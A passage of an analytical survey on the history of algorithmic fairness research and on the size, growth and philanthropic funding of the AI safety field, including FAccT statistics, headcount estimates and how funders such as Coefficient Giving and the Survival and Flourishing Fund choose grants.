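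The argument for equal error rates is that a wrong score may keep a defendant who would not have reoffended in jail for months, and the chance of that should not depend on race. But as the table shows, error rates can differ even when equally risky people get the same score, so unequal error rates alone do not prove that a program is biased. The county could equalise the error rates by using a higher cut-off for Black defendants. It would then treat two people with the same score differently, which would break the rule of Dwork and colleagues if the score is the measure of similarity.

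I would not call either standard the correct one for every use.

Wrongly giving someone a high score does far more harm if it leads to jail than if it leads to an offer of help.

Each part of the dispute belonged to a different discipline. Statisticians could show that the standards conflict. Criminologists knew how much arrests reflect policing, and so how far to trust the base rates. Lawyers had the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a neutral rule can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. Philosophers had theories of what people owe one another. In a study of how the two sides argued, the legal scholar Hamilton (2019) lists their strategies, starting with the choice of which error to measure.

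The COMPAS case was attractive to researchers because the data were public, the arithmetic was simple and the stakes were obvious. But it cannot have started the field, because the workshop and its main questions already existed.

### The first FAT* conference

Barocas and his colleagues turned the workshop into a conference with its own peer review, held at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018. They called it FAT*, with an asterisk because it also took in earlier workshops on recommender systems, language processing and the transparency of data. The announcement from FAT* (2018) promised 17 peer-reviewed papers, six tutorials and more than 450 attendees, and FAT* filled every place and opened a waiting list. (The announcement says the workshop had been running for "over four years", which does not fit a start in December 2014.)

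Sweeney gave the opening lecture and Deborah Hellman, a law professor, gave the other keynote. The two prizes for best paper went to a mathematical study of how much accuracy a program loses when it has to be fair, and a case study of a program that helps staff at a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania decide which calls to investigate. A month later a group of experts met to take stock of the research. Chouldechova and Roth (2018) reported the group's view in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, which was that interest had exploded but the basic science was still "in a nascent state".

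### Gender Shades

The best-known paper in PMLR's proceedings of the 2018 *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* is "Gender Shades" by Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research. They tested three commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph.

Existing collections of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so a program could do badly on darker faces and still score well overall. Buolamwini and Gebru made a new collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They labelled each face by gender and skin type, using a scale from dermatology for skin type, and measured errors for each combination.

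No program misjudged the gender of lighter-skinned men more than 0.8% of the time, but Microsoft's was wrong for 20.8% of darker-skinned women, Face++'s for 34.5% and IBM's for 34.7%. Overall results for women or for darker-skinned people would have hidden much of this gap. However, the test allowed only two genders, and it measured how well the programs guessed gender, whereas police forces mostly use such software to recognise individuals.

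In a follow-up published in 2019, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the three companies' programs again. Errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the original test had not covered, misclassified about 31% and 23% of these women. The comparison suggests that publicly naming the companies made a difference, but five companies are too few to prove it, and a company can improve its results on a known test without improving its product equally for everyone. Like Sweeney, Buolamwini and Gebru had needed no permission or inside access from the companies. Audits of this kind became one of the field's standard methods.

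### New institutions

Researchers on fairness also needed places to work, and many of their questions fitted badly into a single university department. Several organisations appeared within four years:

| Organisation | Founded | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Data & Society | 2014 | A research institute in New York, founded by danah boyd, that studies the social effects of data and automation |
| Partnership on AI | 2016 | A body set up by Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft to develop good practice, later joined by non-profits and universities |
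| AI Now Institute | 2017 | A research institute founded at New York University by Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker to study the social implications of AI |
| AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) | 2018 | An annual conference run by two scientific societies for computing and AI |

Data & Society and AI Now gave social scientists and legal scholars posts in which AI was their main subject. By contrast, the companies whose products the researchers criticised founded the Partnership on AI. The AIES conference first met in the same month as FAT*. Its scope included how to give machines acceptable values, a question closer to AI safety.

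### The growth of FAccT

FAT* later changed its name to FAccT. Its programme chairs publish figures on submissions, which FAccT (2025) gives for 2024 and 2025 and FAccT (2026) for the latest meeting:

| Year | Papers submitted | Papers accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 725 | about 175 | 24.1% |
| 2025 | 812 | 218 | 26.8% |
| 2026 | 985 | 325 | 33% |

The 2026 conference, the ninth, took place in Montréal from 25 to 28 June and accepted about 19 times as many papers as the first. Acceptances rose by 49% in a year, partly because reviewers could, for the first time, ask authors to revise and resubmit a paper. Of the 325 accepted papers, 216 came through that route. Submissions, which rose by 21% over the same year, are therefore a better guide to growth.

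Attendance seems to have grown much less than the number of papers. ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens to Shape the Future* (2025) puts expected attendance at more than 500, up from 450 in 2018. Both figures are forecasts from press releases, and the 2025 meeting was also streamed online.

The conference's own members have criticised what it publishes. Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, examined the 224 papers from 2018 to 2021 and found that machine learning and quantitative work on fairness dominated, at the expense of AI policy and governance. They also surveyed people connected with the conference, who complained about its peer review, lack of inclusivity and close ties to industry. Only 60 of the 918 people they contacted replied, so the complaints may come from an unusually dissatisfied minority. Of the 54 who described their politics,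 none chose "conservative" or "libertarian".

The subjects of the papers accepted in 2026 give some support to the complaint about governance. Evaluation was the main focus of 115 papers and people's experiences with AI systems the main focus of another 78, while 30 focused mainly on law and policy. In a paper for that year's conference, Dudy, Simson and Long (2026) describe a more open way of taking stock, in which participants wrote statements and voted on them.

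The chairs' most practical worry was finding enough reviewers. FAccT had almost 700 reviewers in 2025 but only 640 in 2026, when there were a fifth more papers to review, and some stopped responding partway through. The chairs advised their successors to start recruiting early.

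## How many people work in the field, and how fast is it growing?

No professional body registers AI safety researchers, so anyone counting them has to list the organisations and guess how many people at each one work on safety. Using this method, Stephen McAleese estimated in 2022 that about 300 people did technical research and about 100 did non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put the numbers at about 600 and 500. Both counts are in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their working time on safety count as one.

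The 2025 technical list covers 70 organisations and 629 full-time-equivalent staff, 604 of them at organisations still active that year. More than half the organisations have five people or fewer, and many are a single professor's research group. The six largest account for over a third of the active total: the British government's AI Security Institute (50), the AI company Anthropic (40), METR (31), Google DeepMind (30), Apart Research (30) and Goodfire (29), which studies the inner workings of models.

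The non-technical list covers 49 organisations and 500 FTEs, though the published table shows only 45 and 489. Its largest entry is the European AI Office, a regulator, with 50 FTEs. Pause AI, a campaign group, has 20, and Open Philanthropy has 15. The combined total of 1,100 therefore includes people who work on AI safety in any capacity, and far fewer of them are researchers.

### How McAleese made the estimates

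McAleese found organisations through web searches and Google's Gemini. For each one, he checked the staff page, LinkedIn, and the organisation's publications and their authors, then wrote down a number he described as "an intuitive guess".

People who worked at the listed organisations could check some of these guesses. A member of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI thought it had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 McAleese had listed. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed FTEs worked on the risks of advanced AI, and the rest on broader questions of ethics and governance. Another reader noticed that Apart Research was mistakenly listed twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. The corrected list has a single entry of 30, and the active technical total is now 604 instead of 620.

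The figures for AI companies are probably too low. McAleese gives Google DeepMind 30 technical FTEs, OpenAI 15 and Anthropic 40. One reader put DeepMind's safety team alone at more than 40. McAleese said he counted only teams whose published research suggested they worked full time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of how models reach their outputs). He accepted that this could miss many employees who work on safety some of the time. His figure for OpenAI fell from 20 in 2022 to 15, although the company had grown about tenfold since 2021.

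Universities have the same problem on a larger scale. Someone who calls herself a language-model researcher but spends half her week on alignment methods is not on the list. The Berkeley reader told McAleese that he was really counting people who work at AI safety organisations, and McAleese agreed.

The two counts also differ in scope. In 2022 McAleese counted work on existential risk and left out problems such as bias, but his 2025 non-technical list includes the AI Now Institute, which belongs to the ethics community. Going by the founding dates in his table, about 120 of the 489 non-technical FTEs are at organisations that existed in 2022 but were missing from his earlier list. Up to 30% of the apparent rise from 100 to 500 may therefore come from adding these organisations to the list.

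In the technical count, some changes in who was included raise the apparent growth and others lower it. The 2025 list adds about 20 groups and individuals, with roughly 150 FTEs in total, who were already active in 2022. But it drops a catch-all entry of 80 FTEs that the 2022 count included for independent researchers, students and people on training programmes. The doubling from 300 to 600 is believable, but including a somewhat different set of people could have made the increase noticeably larger or smaller.

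### What the growth rate depends on

McAleese fitted curves to his data for 2010 to 2025 and found that the number of technical organisations grew by 24% a year and the number of technical FTEs by 21%. Growth between his two headcounts, taken three years apart, was faster, with the unrounded totals rising from 277 to 604, or about 30% a year.

Part of the gap arises because the curve includes the slow years before 2020. The rest comes from how McAleese filled in the past, since he had no staff numbers for earlier years. In 2022 he assumed that an organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its present size. In 2025 he gave each organisation its present size for every year since its founding. The table shows what this does to a group that began in 2015 and had ten staff in 2025:

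| Year | Staff under the 2022 method | Staff under the 2025 method |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 | 10 |
| 2020 | 5 or 6 | 10 |
| 2025 | 10 | 10 |

The group grows tenfold in a decade under the first method and not at all under the second. The 2025 method counts growth only when a new organisation appears, so it overstates the field's early size and understates how fast it grew later.

The effect is large for 2015, when the model shows roughly 50 technical FTEs. A reader familiar with the field at the time would have guessed 30 at most, and McAleese agreed that his number was too high. Only five entries on his list go back that far: MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind, the company GoodAI and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Together they have 56 FTEs, but 30 of those are DeepMind's 2025 safety staff, and the company had far fewer in 2015. Without DeepMind the total is 26,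 close to the reader's estimate. Growth from 56 to 604 over ten years works out to 27% a year, compared with 35% if the starting figure was 30.

The older method was not obviously better at forecasting. It predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% below McAleese's later count of 600. Another reader pointed out that his revisions to past years were always upward, as if he kept finding people he had missed. If that pattern holds, the reader suggested, the true 2025 figure is 50% to 100% higher than his count, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. McAleese replied that the longer list and the change of method could each explain part of the revisions. That is fair, but the longer list fits the reader's explanation that earlier counts had missed people.

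For non-technical work, McAleese fitted a straight line and reported growth of about 30% a year. A straight line adds the same number of people every year, so the percentage falls as the field grows, and the 30% must be some kind of average. The rise from 100 to 500 would be 71% a year, but the longer list inflates that figure. McAleese also counted researchers who listed "AI governance" on their Google Scholar profiles, and found 45 in 2022 and over 300 in 2025. Adding a tag takes almost no effort, so this increase partly reflects how fashionable the term has become.

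A similar growth rate comes from MATS, a fellowship programme for new safety researchers. *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) puts growth in the number of researchers in the field at 25% a year, well below growth in applications to the programme. However, McAleese used MATS data to compile his list, so the two figures may not be independent.

### A few hundred or a few thousand?

80,000 Hours' estimate was once close to McAleese's but is now considerably larger. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people*, from January 2023, put the number working directly on reducing the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 400, three-quarters of them in technical research. The organisation was 90% confident that the true number lay between 200 and 1,000. It also estimated, with much less confidence, that about 800 people worked in complementary roles. The agreement with McAleese's figure of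 400 is weak confirmation, because 80,000 Hours averaged three estimates and had based one of them on his list.

80,000 Hours says in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that the 2025 total of 1,100 may be an undercount, since it includes only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. It estimates that "a few thousand people" are focused on the most important risks from advanced AI. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is fairly confident that the number working on misalignment (systems that pursue goals nobody intended) is in the thousands and not the tens of thousands. He bases this on his knowledge of the organisations rather than a count. He says that 80,000 Hours has commissioned newer estimates but has not published them.

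80,000 Hours uses these numbers to argue that the field is neglected. It compares them with the staff of the Nature Conservancy, one of many environmental organisations, which has 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and of the World Health Organization, which has over 8,000. But most of those employees do not do research, and whether a few thousand people is a lot depends on the problem. When one reader compared McAleese's total with the hundreds of thousands of "green jobs" in Britain, another objected on the same grounds.

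### Counting papers

Papers are easier to count than people, and a count of papers can include the work of researchers outside safety organisations. But someone has to decide which papers are about safety, and the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University found no accepted standard for doing so. It wrote its own definition, had analysts label articles by hand, and revised the definition until they could apply it consistently. It then trained a machine learning model to find similar articles in a very large database.

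The resulting definition is extremely broad. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, with algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning among the prominent topics. The total therefore includes much of the research that the ethics community regards as its own. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023. Annual output grew by 312% over that period, or about 33% a year, but safety still made up only about 2% of all AI research. Both totals exclude articles published only in Chinese and research that companies keep private, and the model sometimes includes unrelated articles.

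The newest data, in ETO's *AI safety*, run from 2019 to 2024 and show very uneven growth:

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share of world total | Growth in annual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% |

American growth is about 11% a year and Chinese growth about 36%. Readers of McAleese's list complained that it left out many Chinese groups, and China's faster growth suggests that this omission matters more each year. The United States still has a clearer lead among the most cited articles, with 30% of them compared with China's 16%.

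The American share is not comparable with ETO's earlier figures. ETO previously put it at 30% for 2018 to 2023, which would be about 13,500 articles, more than the 11,829 now listed for a later and busier period. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions better data on where authors work and a new classification of research fields, which presumably account for much of the fall.

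*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 count, uses a much narrower definition. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. A language model sorted each paper into one of four groups based on its title and abstract. Fairness and ethics formed one group and truthfulness and reliability another, so "safety" here mainly means the risks of advanced models.

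| Year | Papers on safety | Papers on all subjects | Safety papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 3 |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 7 |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 7 |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 10 |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 15 |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 42 |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 61 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 83 |

The number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, the first full year in which the conferences could publish much work begun after ChatGPT's release. Some of the growth is in subjects that hardly existed before, such as tests for dangerous capabilities. Interpretability is the largest subject over the whole period, with 657 papers, followed by methods of training models to behave as intended, with 457. Only nine papers are about control, which means preventing a model from doing damage even if it tries to.

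This count misses workshop papers and the field's many preprints and blog posts, and it depends on what authors put in their abstracts. A researcher who has studied adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail) for ten years may now present the same kind of work as AI safety because reviewers and funders have become interested in safety. The count would then include a new safety paper even though the researcher had not changed subject.

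*How much of ML research is about AI safety* also searched the full texts of the safety papers for links to a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 from 2026 that could be checked. The search misses perhaps one in ten connections, but that would barely change the result. Most of the people now publishing safety research at these conferences have no visible tie to the organisations that McAleese would think to list. This supports 80,000 Hours' larger estimate, although many of these authors probably write one safety paper among several others and would each add only a fraction of an FTE.

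### Compared with AI as a whole

AI research was growing quickly too. According to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, it more than doubled between 2017 and 2022, while safety research roughly quadrupled. Converting each measure to a yearly rate makes them easier to compare:

| What grew | Period | Change | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety FTEs (McAleese) | 2022–2025 | 300 to 600 | 26% |
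| Safety articles, broad definition (ETO) | 2018–2023 | up 312% | 33% |
| Safety papers at three conferences | 2019–2025 | 9 to 744 | 109% |
| All AI articles (ETO) | 2017–2022 | more than doubled | at least 15% |
| All papers at three conferences | 2019–2025 | 2,701 to 12,249 | 29% |

Safety papers have grown faster than AI papers in general, on both the broad and the narrow definition. The 109% annual growth rate is largely due to the tiny starting figure, but safety's share of papers at the three conferences also doubled between 2024 and 2026, when the numbers were larger. ETO's figure for safety's share has stayed at 2%, but this hides a similar rise because each figure averages six years of articles. In the newest data, the share appears to be a little under 3%. ETO's country figures imply about 56,000 safety articles from 2019 to 2024. In the same years, there were nearly 200,000 articles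 on AI in medicine, roughly a tenth of all AI research.

Other parts of AI grew even faster. Articles on large language models increased by 886% between 2019 and 2024. They numbered more than 130,000, over twice as many as articles on AI safety as ETO broadly defines it. Research on AI in medicine grew by 213% from a far larger base.

The comparison is less favourable for staff. One of McAleese's readers used the number of machine learning papers and the expansion of the leading companies to estimate that the workforce making AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40% a year. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, or 78% a year, though many of them work in sales, support and other jobs outside research. The size of the workforce making AI more capable is as uncertain as the size of the safety field. In 2022 Todd put it at more than 100,000 researchers, but McAleese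 thought the true figure was far lower, because he would count only people who advance the state of the art.

If the reader's figure of 30% to 40% is right, the number of dedicated safety staff has grown more slowly than the number of people who make AI more capable, even while safety's share of conference papers was rising. This is possible because most of the new safety papers come from researchers outside the organisations that McAleese counted.

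## Which foundations and donors have paid for the work, and how do they choose?

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, supplies most of the charitable money for AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune by co-founding Facebook and the software company Asana. Smaller funders pay for much of the rest, and some choose projects very differently. A mostly separate group of foundations supports research on AI ethics.

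### What donors have given

No one has measured funding in the same way for the whole period. The earliest estimates, by Farquhar and republished by AI Impacts, cover what organisations spent on reducing the risk from superintelligent machines, while most later figures count what funders granted or promised. In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI did almost all the work on this risk. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had their own programmes.

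| Year | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending by the two institutes |
| 2015 | $3.3 million | Spending by the field |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | Spending by the field |
| 2017 | $9 million to $10.5 million | A forecast of spending, made in February |
| 2019 | $40 million | Giving by donors linked to effective altruism |
| 2023 | about $80 million | Grants from three large funds |
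| 2024 | $168 million | Commitments by Coefficient Giving alone |
| 2025 | $351 million | Commitments by Coefficient Giving alone |
| 2026 | over $1 billion | Commitments that Coefficient Giving expects to make this year |

The range for 2017 comes from two versions of Farquhar's forecast for the whole field. AI Impacts' copy gives $10.5 million, while McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2025) cites the same work for about $9 million. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy awarded $30 million to OpenAI alone in 2017, about three times the forecast. Farquhar made the forecast early in 2017 and counted money in the year an organisation would spend it.

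The 2019 figure comes from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). Large grants that cover several years make any single year misleading, so 80,000 Hours averaged Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 to 2019 and added a guess for other donors. It called the results "extremely rough". AI received about 10% of the $416 million that these donors gave to all causes, compared with 44% for global health. Attendees at a 2020 meeting of effective altruism leaders thought AI should get 28% of the movement's money and labour combined, about twice the share 80,000 Hours estimated it was getting.

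McAleese estimates that in 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $46 million to AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund $4.3 million. His totals exclude a $665 million cryptocurrency gift that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021, which was about twice the total of all the AI safety grants he had found from Open Philanthropy.

Coefficient Giving provided $351 million in 2025 and other funders provided roughly $140 million, for a total of a little below $500 million. The true figure may be lower, because some money passes through two funders and gets counted twice.

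### Three figures for the same year

Coefficient Giving's figure of $168 million for 2024 is far higher than others had estimated. An outside tally of its public grants for AI safety that year came to about $64 million, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, gave a figure of roughly $50 million. All three could be correct because they cover different things.

Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, counted only technical research projects. The $168 million in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* also includes security and field-building, meaning training programmes, courses and other work that brings people into the field. The funder has often filed such grants outside its separate heading for AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support* records $2,381,609 for the MATS fellowship in May 2024 under "Global Catastrophic Risks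 Capacity Building", so a total of only the grants under the AI heading would miss it.

The public database also leaves out most of the money that other donors give on the funder's advice. Berger put their share at about 15% of the money the organisation raised or directed in 2024. If the same share applied to AI safety, it would account for about $25 million of the $104 million gap, so the difference in scope probably explains more of it. Even the $168 million total may understate the funder's overall support for AI work, since the funder's description of it does not mention policy work.

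Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) implies a much higher total for all donors. It puts climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024. AI safety would therefore have received $450 million to $750 million, which is hard to reconcile with what the known funders report. The comparison appeared in an appeal for new donors and is best treated as a rough indication of scale.

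### How Open Philanthropy chose AI

When Tuna and Moskovitz began planning how to give their money away, most people told them to follow their passions. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that this advice did not help them much because they had no particular cause in mind. They started a joint project with the charity evaluator GiveWell to compare causes and recommend grants, instead of hiring staff for their foundation, Good Ventures. The project became Open Philanthropy.

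Its staff look for causes that are important, neglected and tractable. A cause is important if it greatly affects many people, neglected if other donors give it little attention relative to its size, and tractable if funding can lead to progress. A problem that nobody else funds may be an unusually good use of money, or other donors may have good reasons not to fund it.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made the case for funding work on AI in 2016. He put the chance of "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, at 10% or more within 20 years. He expected most of the effects to be good, but thought that misuse or a major accident could cause a global catastrophe. The problem also counted as neglected, because few other philanthropists were working on it. Tractability was the hardest part to show, because almost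 no established research groups existed to receive grants, so Open Philanthropy spent heavily on creating them. Campos and Schiff describe grants for young researchers, conferences, fellowships and new organisations, and put the total for the field at $330 million by 2023.

In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff also explain why the funder has trouble learning from its results. An environmental charity can measure carbon dioxide or count species, but a donor who wants to prevent human extinction has no earlier cases for comparison. If the catastrophe never happens, nobody can tell which grants helped, if any.

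Donors in this field also ask what would have happened without their funding. If a researcher wins a grant and makes a discovery that ten other teams were close to making, the grant only brought the discovery forward a little. The grant's value is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe.

Critics and defenders of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI agree on the facts of the grant but disagree about what OpenAI would have done without it. Critics say that the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up the technology whose dangers worried the donor. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, or slightly earlier, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over how much the company focused on safety. But if OpenAI could easily have replaced the money, it is less clear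 why the grant would have given Open Philanthropy much influence.

### Catching up in 2025

By Berger's own account, Open Philanthropy expanded its support for technical safety too slowly. It had struggled to hire senior staff, and in late 2023 only one of its grantmakers worked mainly on technical safety. It was also disappointed by its earlier technical grants and slow to see that better AI models were making such research more useful. Researchers could now test some dangers on real systems, where before they could only argue about them.

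Early in 2025, Open Philanthropy requested proposals for the research it most wanted and offered at least $40 million over the following months. That was almost as much as it had committed to technical research in all of 2024, and several times what the Future of Life Institute had offered with Elon Musk's money ten years earlier.

Open Philanthropy had mostly found grantees through its staff's own research. With a public request for proposals, a funder can reach people its staff have never met, but it also signals to researchers what it would like them to study. The organisation has used such calls for policy work too. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, with a deadline in January 2026, invited individuals and organisations anywhere in the world to send a first expression of interest.

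Technical work was part of a larger expansion. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. The new name was meant to reflect this wider group of donors. On these figures, about a third of the total went to technical AI safety, security and field-building.

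### The expansion of 2026 and Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. That grant almost equals the funder's total for 2024. Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, will receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, will receive $68 million over three years.

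These sums are commitments, and the recipients will spend much of the money after 2026. The workforce is also growing more slowly than the sums suggest, because Coefficient Giving has encouraged its grantees to ask for more computing power and higher salaries, which do not by themselves add researchers.

The funder says it is hurrying because its staff think transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and because they expect a wave of new donors, including employees of AI companies. They want organisations to be ready to use that money well. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so the staff think a dollar now is worth more than a dollar in two years.

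Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations to move faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman founded an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, and Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for it 12 days after the first conversation. This speed spares good applicants months of waiting, but it also means that fewer people check for mistakes, in a field where funders may never find out that a grant was a mistake.

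Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, which began in September 2026, calls for "philanthropic founders" to build new institutions for AI, similar to aviation's independent accident investigators and finance's outside auditors. It offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, with more for exceptional teams. It also uses talent scouts and pays a bounty to people who refer successful founders.

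The project assumes that people are scarcer than money. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving employee makes the narrower claim that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, but only a tiny number of advisers can find and check projects for them. The post is a recruitment advertisement, so its author had reason to stress the shortage, but Coefficient Giving's own account of its growth also names staff time as the main limit.

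### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn, who paid for the Puerto Rico conference in 2015, gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The fund has made grants since 2019 and gave about $35 million to AI safety in 2025. McAleese found that SFF's median AI safety grant was $100,000, compared with $257,000 for Open Philanthropy.

The fund calls its method the S-process, where the S stands for simulation. Organisations apply, and several recommenders who know the field assess them. Each recommender estimates how much good the first dollars given to an applicant would do, and how quickly the value of further dollars would fall. The recommenders then discuss their estimates and revise them. The donor similarly estimates how valuable it would be to let each recommender direct more of the money. A computer program uses all these numbers to simulate how the money would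 be divided, and the donor can adjust the result before paying.

An invented example with two recommenders, Ana and Ben, shows the effect in simplified form. They score the value of each successive $100,000 to three applicants:

| Applicant | Ana's scores for the first, second and third $100,000 | Ben's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Research laboratory | 10, 7, 3 | 6, 3, 1 |
| Training course | 6, 5, 1 | 6, 5, 1 |
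| Theory group | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 8, 2 |

Suppose the donor gives each of them $200,000 to direct, and the program lets them take turns, $100,000 at a time. Ana starts with the laboratory, which she scores at 10. Ben chooses the theory group, which he scores at 9. On her second turn, Ana's score is 7 for another $100,000 to the laboratory and 6 for a first $100,000 to the course, so she chooses the laboratory again. Ben scores another $100,000 for the theory group at 8 and chooses it again. The laboratory and the theory group each get $200,000, and the course gets nothing.

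A committee that averaged the scores would instead split the $400,000 between the laboratory and the course. The average scores are 8 and 5 for the laboratory's first two payments, 6 and 5 for the course's, and only 4.5 and 4 for the theory group's. Averaging favours applicants whom every member quite likes, while taking turns lets a member fund a project they are enthusiastic about even if a colleague thinks it worthless.

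If the donor adds another $100,000 for each recommender to direct, both give it to the course, because the laboratory and the theory group now have less use for more money. If the donor trusts only Ana and lets her direct the original $400,000, she gives half to the laboratory and half to the course. The grants therefore depend heavily on both the recommenders' scores and the donor's opinion of the recommenders.

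Scoring applicants is demanding work for the recommenders. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has been a recommender three times, struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, but by 2024 he had more good ones than he could examine properly. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* he says he worked well beyond the required hours in both 2024 and 2025 and still had to rely on rules of thumb. He also gave low priority to training programmes because he expected other recommenders to favour them. That is sensible if he guessed right, but if several recommenders make the same guess, good training programmes will get less money even though no recommender thinks badly of them.

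A newer fund, Lightcone Commons, also uses the S-process. Tallinn and Moskovitz are among its first donors. The fund aims to take up less of applicants' and recommenders' time and to hold four rounds a year.

### Small grants and regranting

The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants that are too small for most large funders, such as six months' pay for a researcher to try out an idea. It began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The fund pools donations, and its managers choose which applicants to support. McAleese puts its median AI safety grant at $25,000, about a tenth of Open Philanthropy's. Many of its grants have gone to individuals who were learning the subject, changing careers or working independently.

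Anyone can donate to the fund, but it has also depended on larger donors. About 40% of its income in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy. In 2023 the two organisations began to separate, and Open Philanthropy temporarily switched to matching other people's donations. That September, the fund's managers said they were about $450,000 a month short. The fund has recently been in transition again, and payments have sometimes been delayed.

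In regranting, a donor gives a budget to someone with good contacts, who decides which projects to support without a committee. Manifund, a platform founded in 2023, works partly this way. It publishes its grants and can sometimes complete one within days. In 2025 it made 234 grants worth about $6 million in total, an average of roughly $26,000.

Mowshowitz argues that this kind of local knowledge is valuable because large funders have usually already seen the projects that are easy to find and explain. If such a project still lacks money, the most likely reason is that several funders rejected it. A donor who knows of a good researcher whom the large funders have never met does not face that problem. But regranters tend to know people like themselves, and a newcomer without the right acquaintances may find an open application fairer.

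### Advisers and newer foundations

Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mostly advises wealthy donors. Its staff draw up a plan for each donor and recommend grants, and it also runs pooled funds. It directed more than $60 million in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. Donors to its private funds receive reports that the public does not see. Keeping these reports private lets the funds support confidential projects but makes the funds harder for outsiders to judge.

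Coefficient Giving now also advises outside donors, including more than 20 individuals who give to AI safety. It says it can usually offer them grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. One reason is that Good Ventures declines some projects the advisers like, such as some at certain conservative policy groups. Another is that many grantees want most of their income to come from other sources, so each new dollar from elsewhere lets them accept another from Good Ventures. These reasons are plausible, but the estimate is Coefficient Giving's own and appears in its appeal for clients.

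Two other foundations have narrower interests. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit founded in 2019 and once called the Center for Emerging Risk Research, concentrates on the misuse of AI, cooperation between advanced AI systems, and the welfare of such systems. It gave about $30 million in 2025 and plans to give $100 million in 2026. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, supports academic research. Its first programme on the science of AI safety made 27 grants totalling $10 million. Most of its other AI money goes to applying AI in science and making AI more capable.

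### The rise and collapse of the FTX Future Fund

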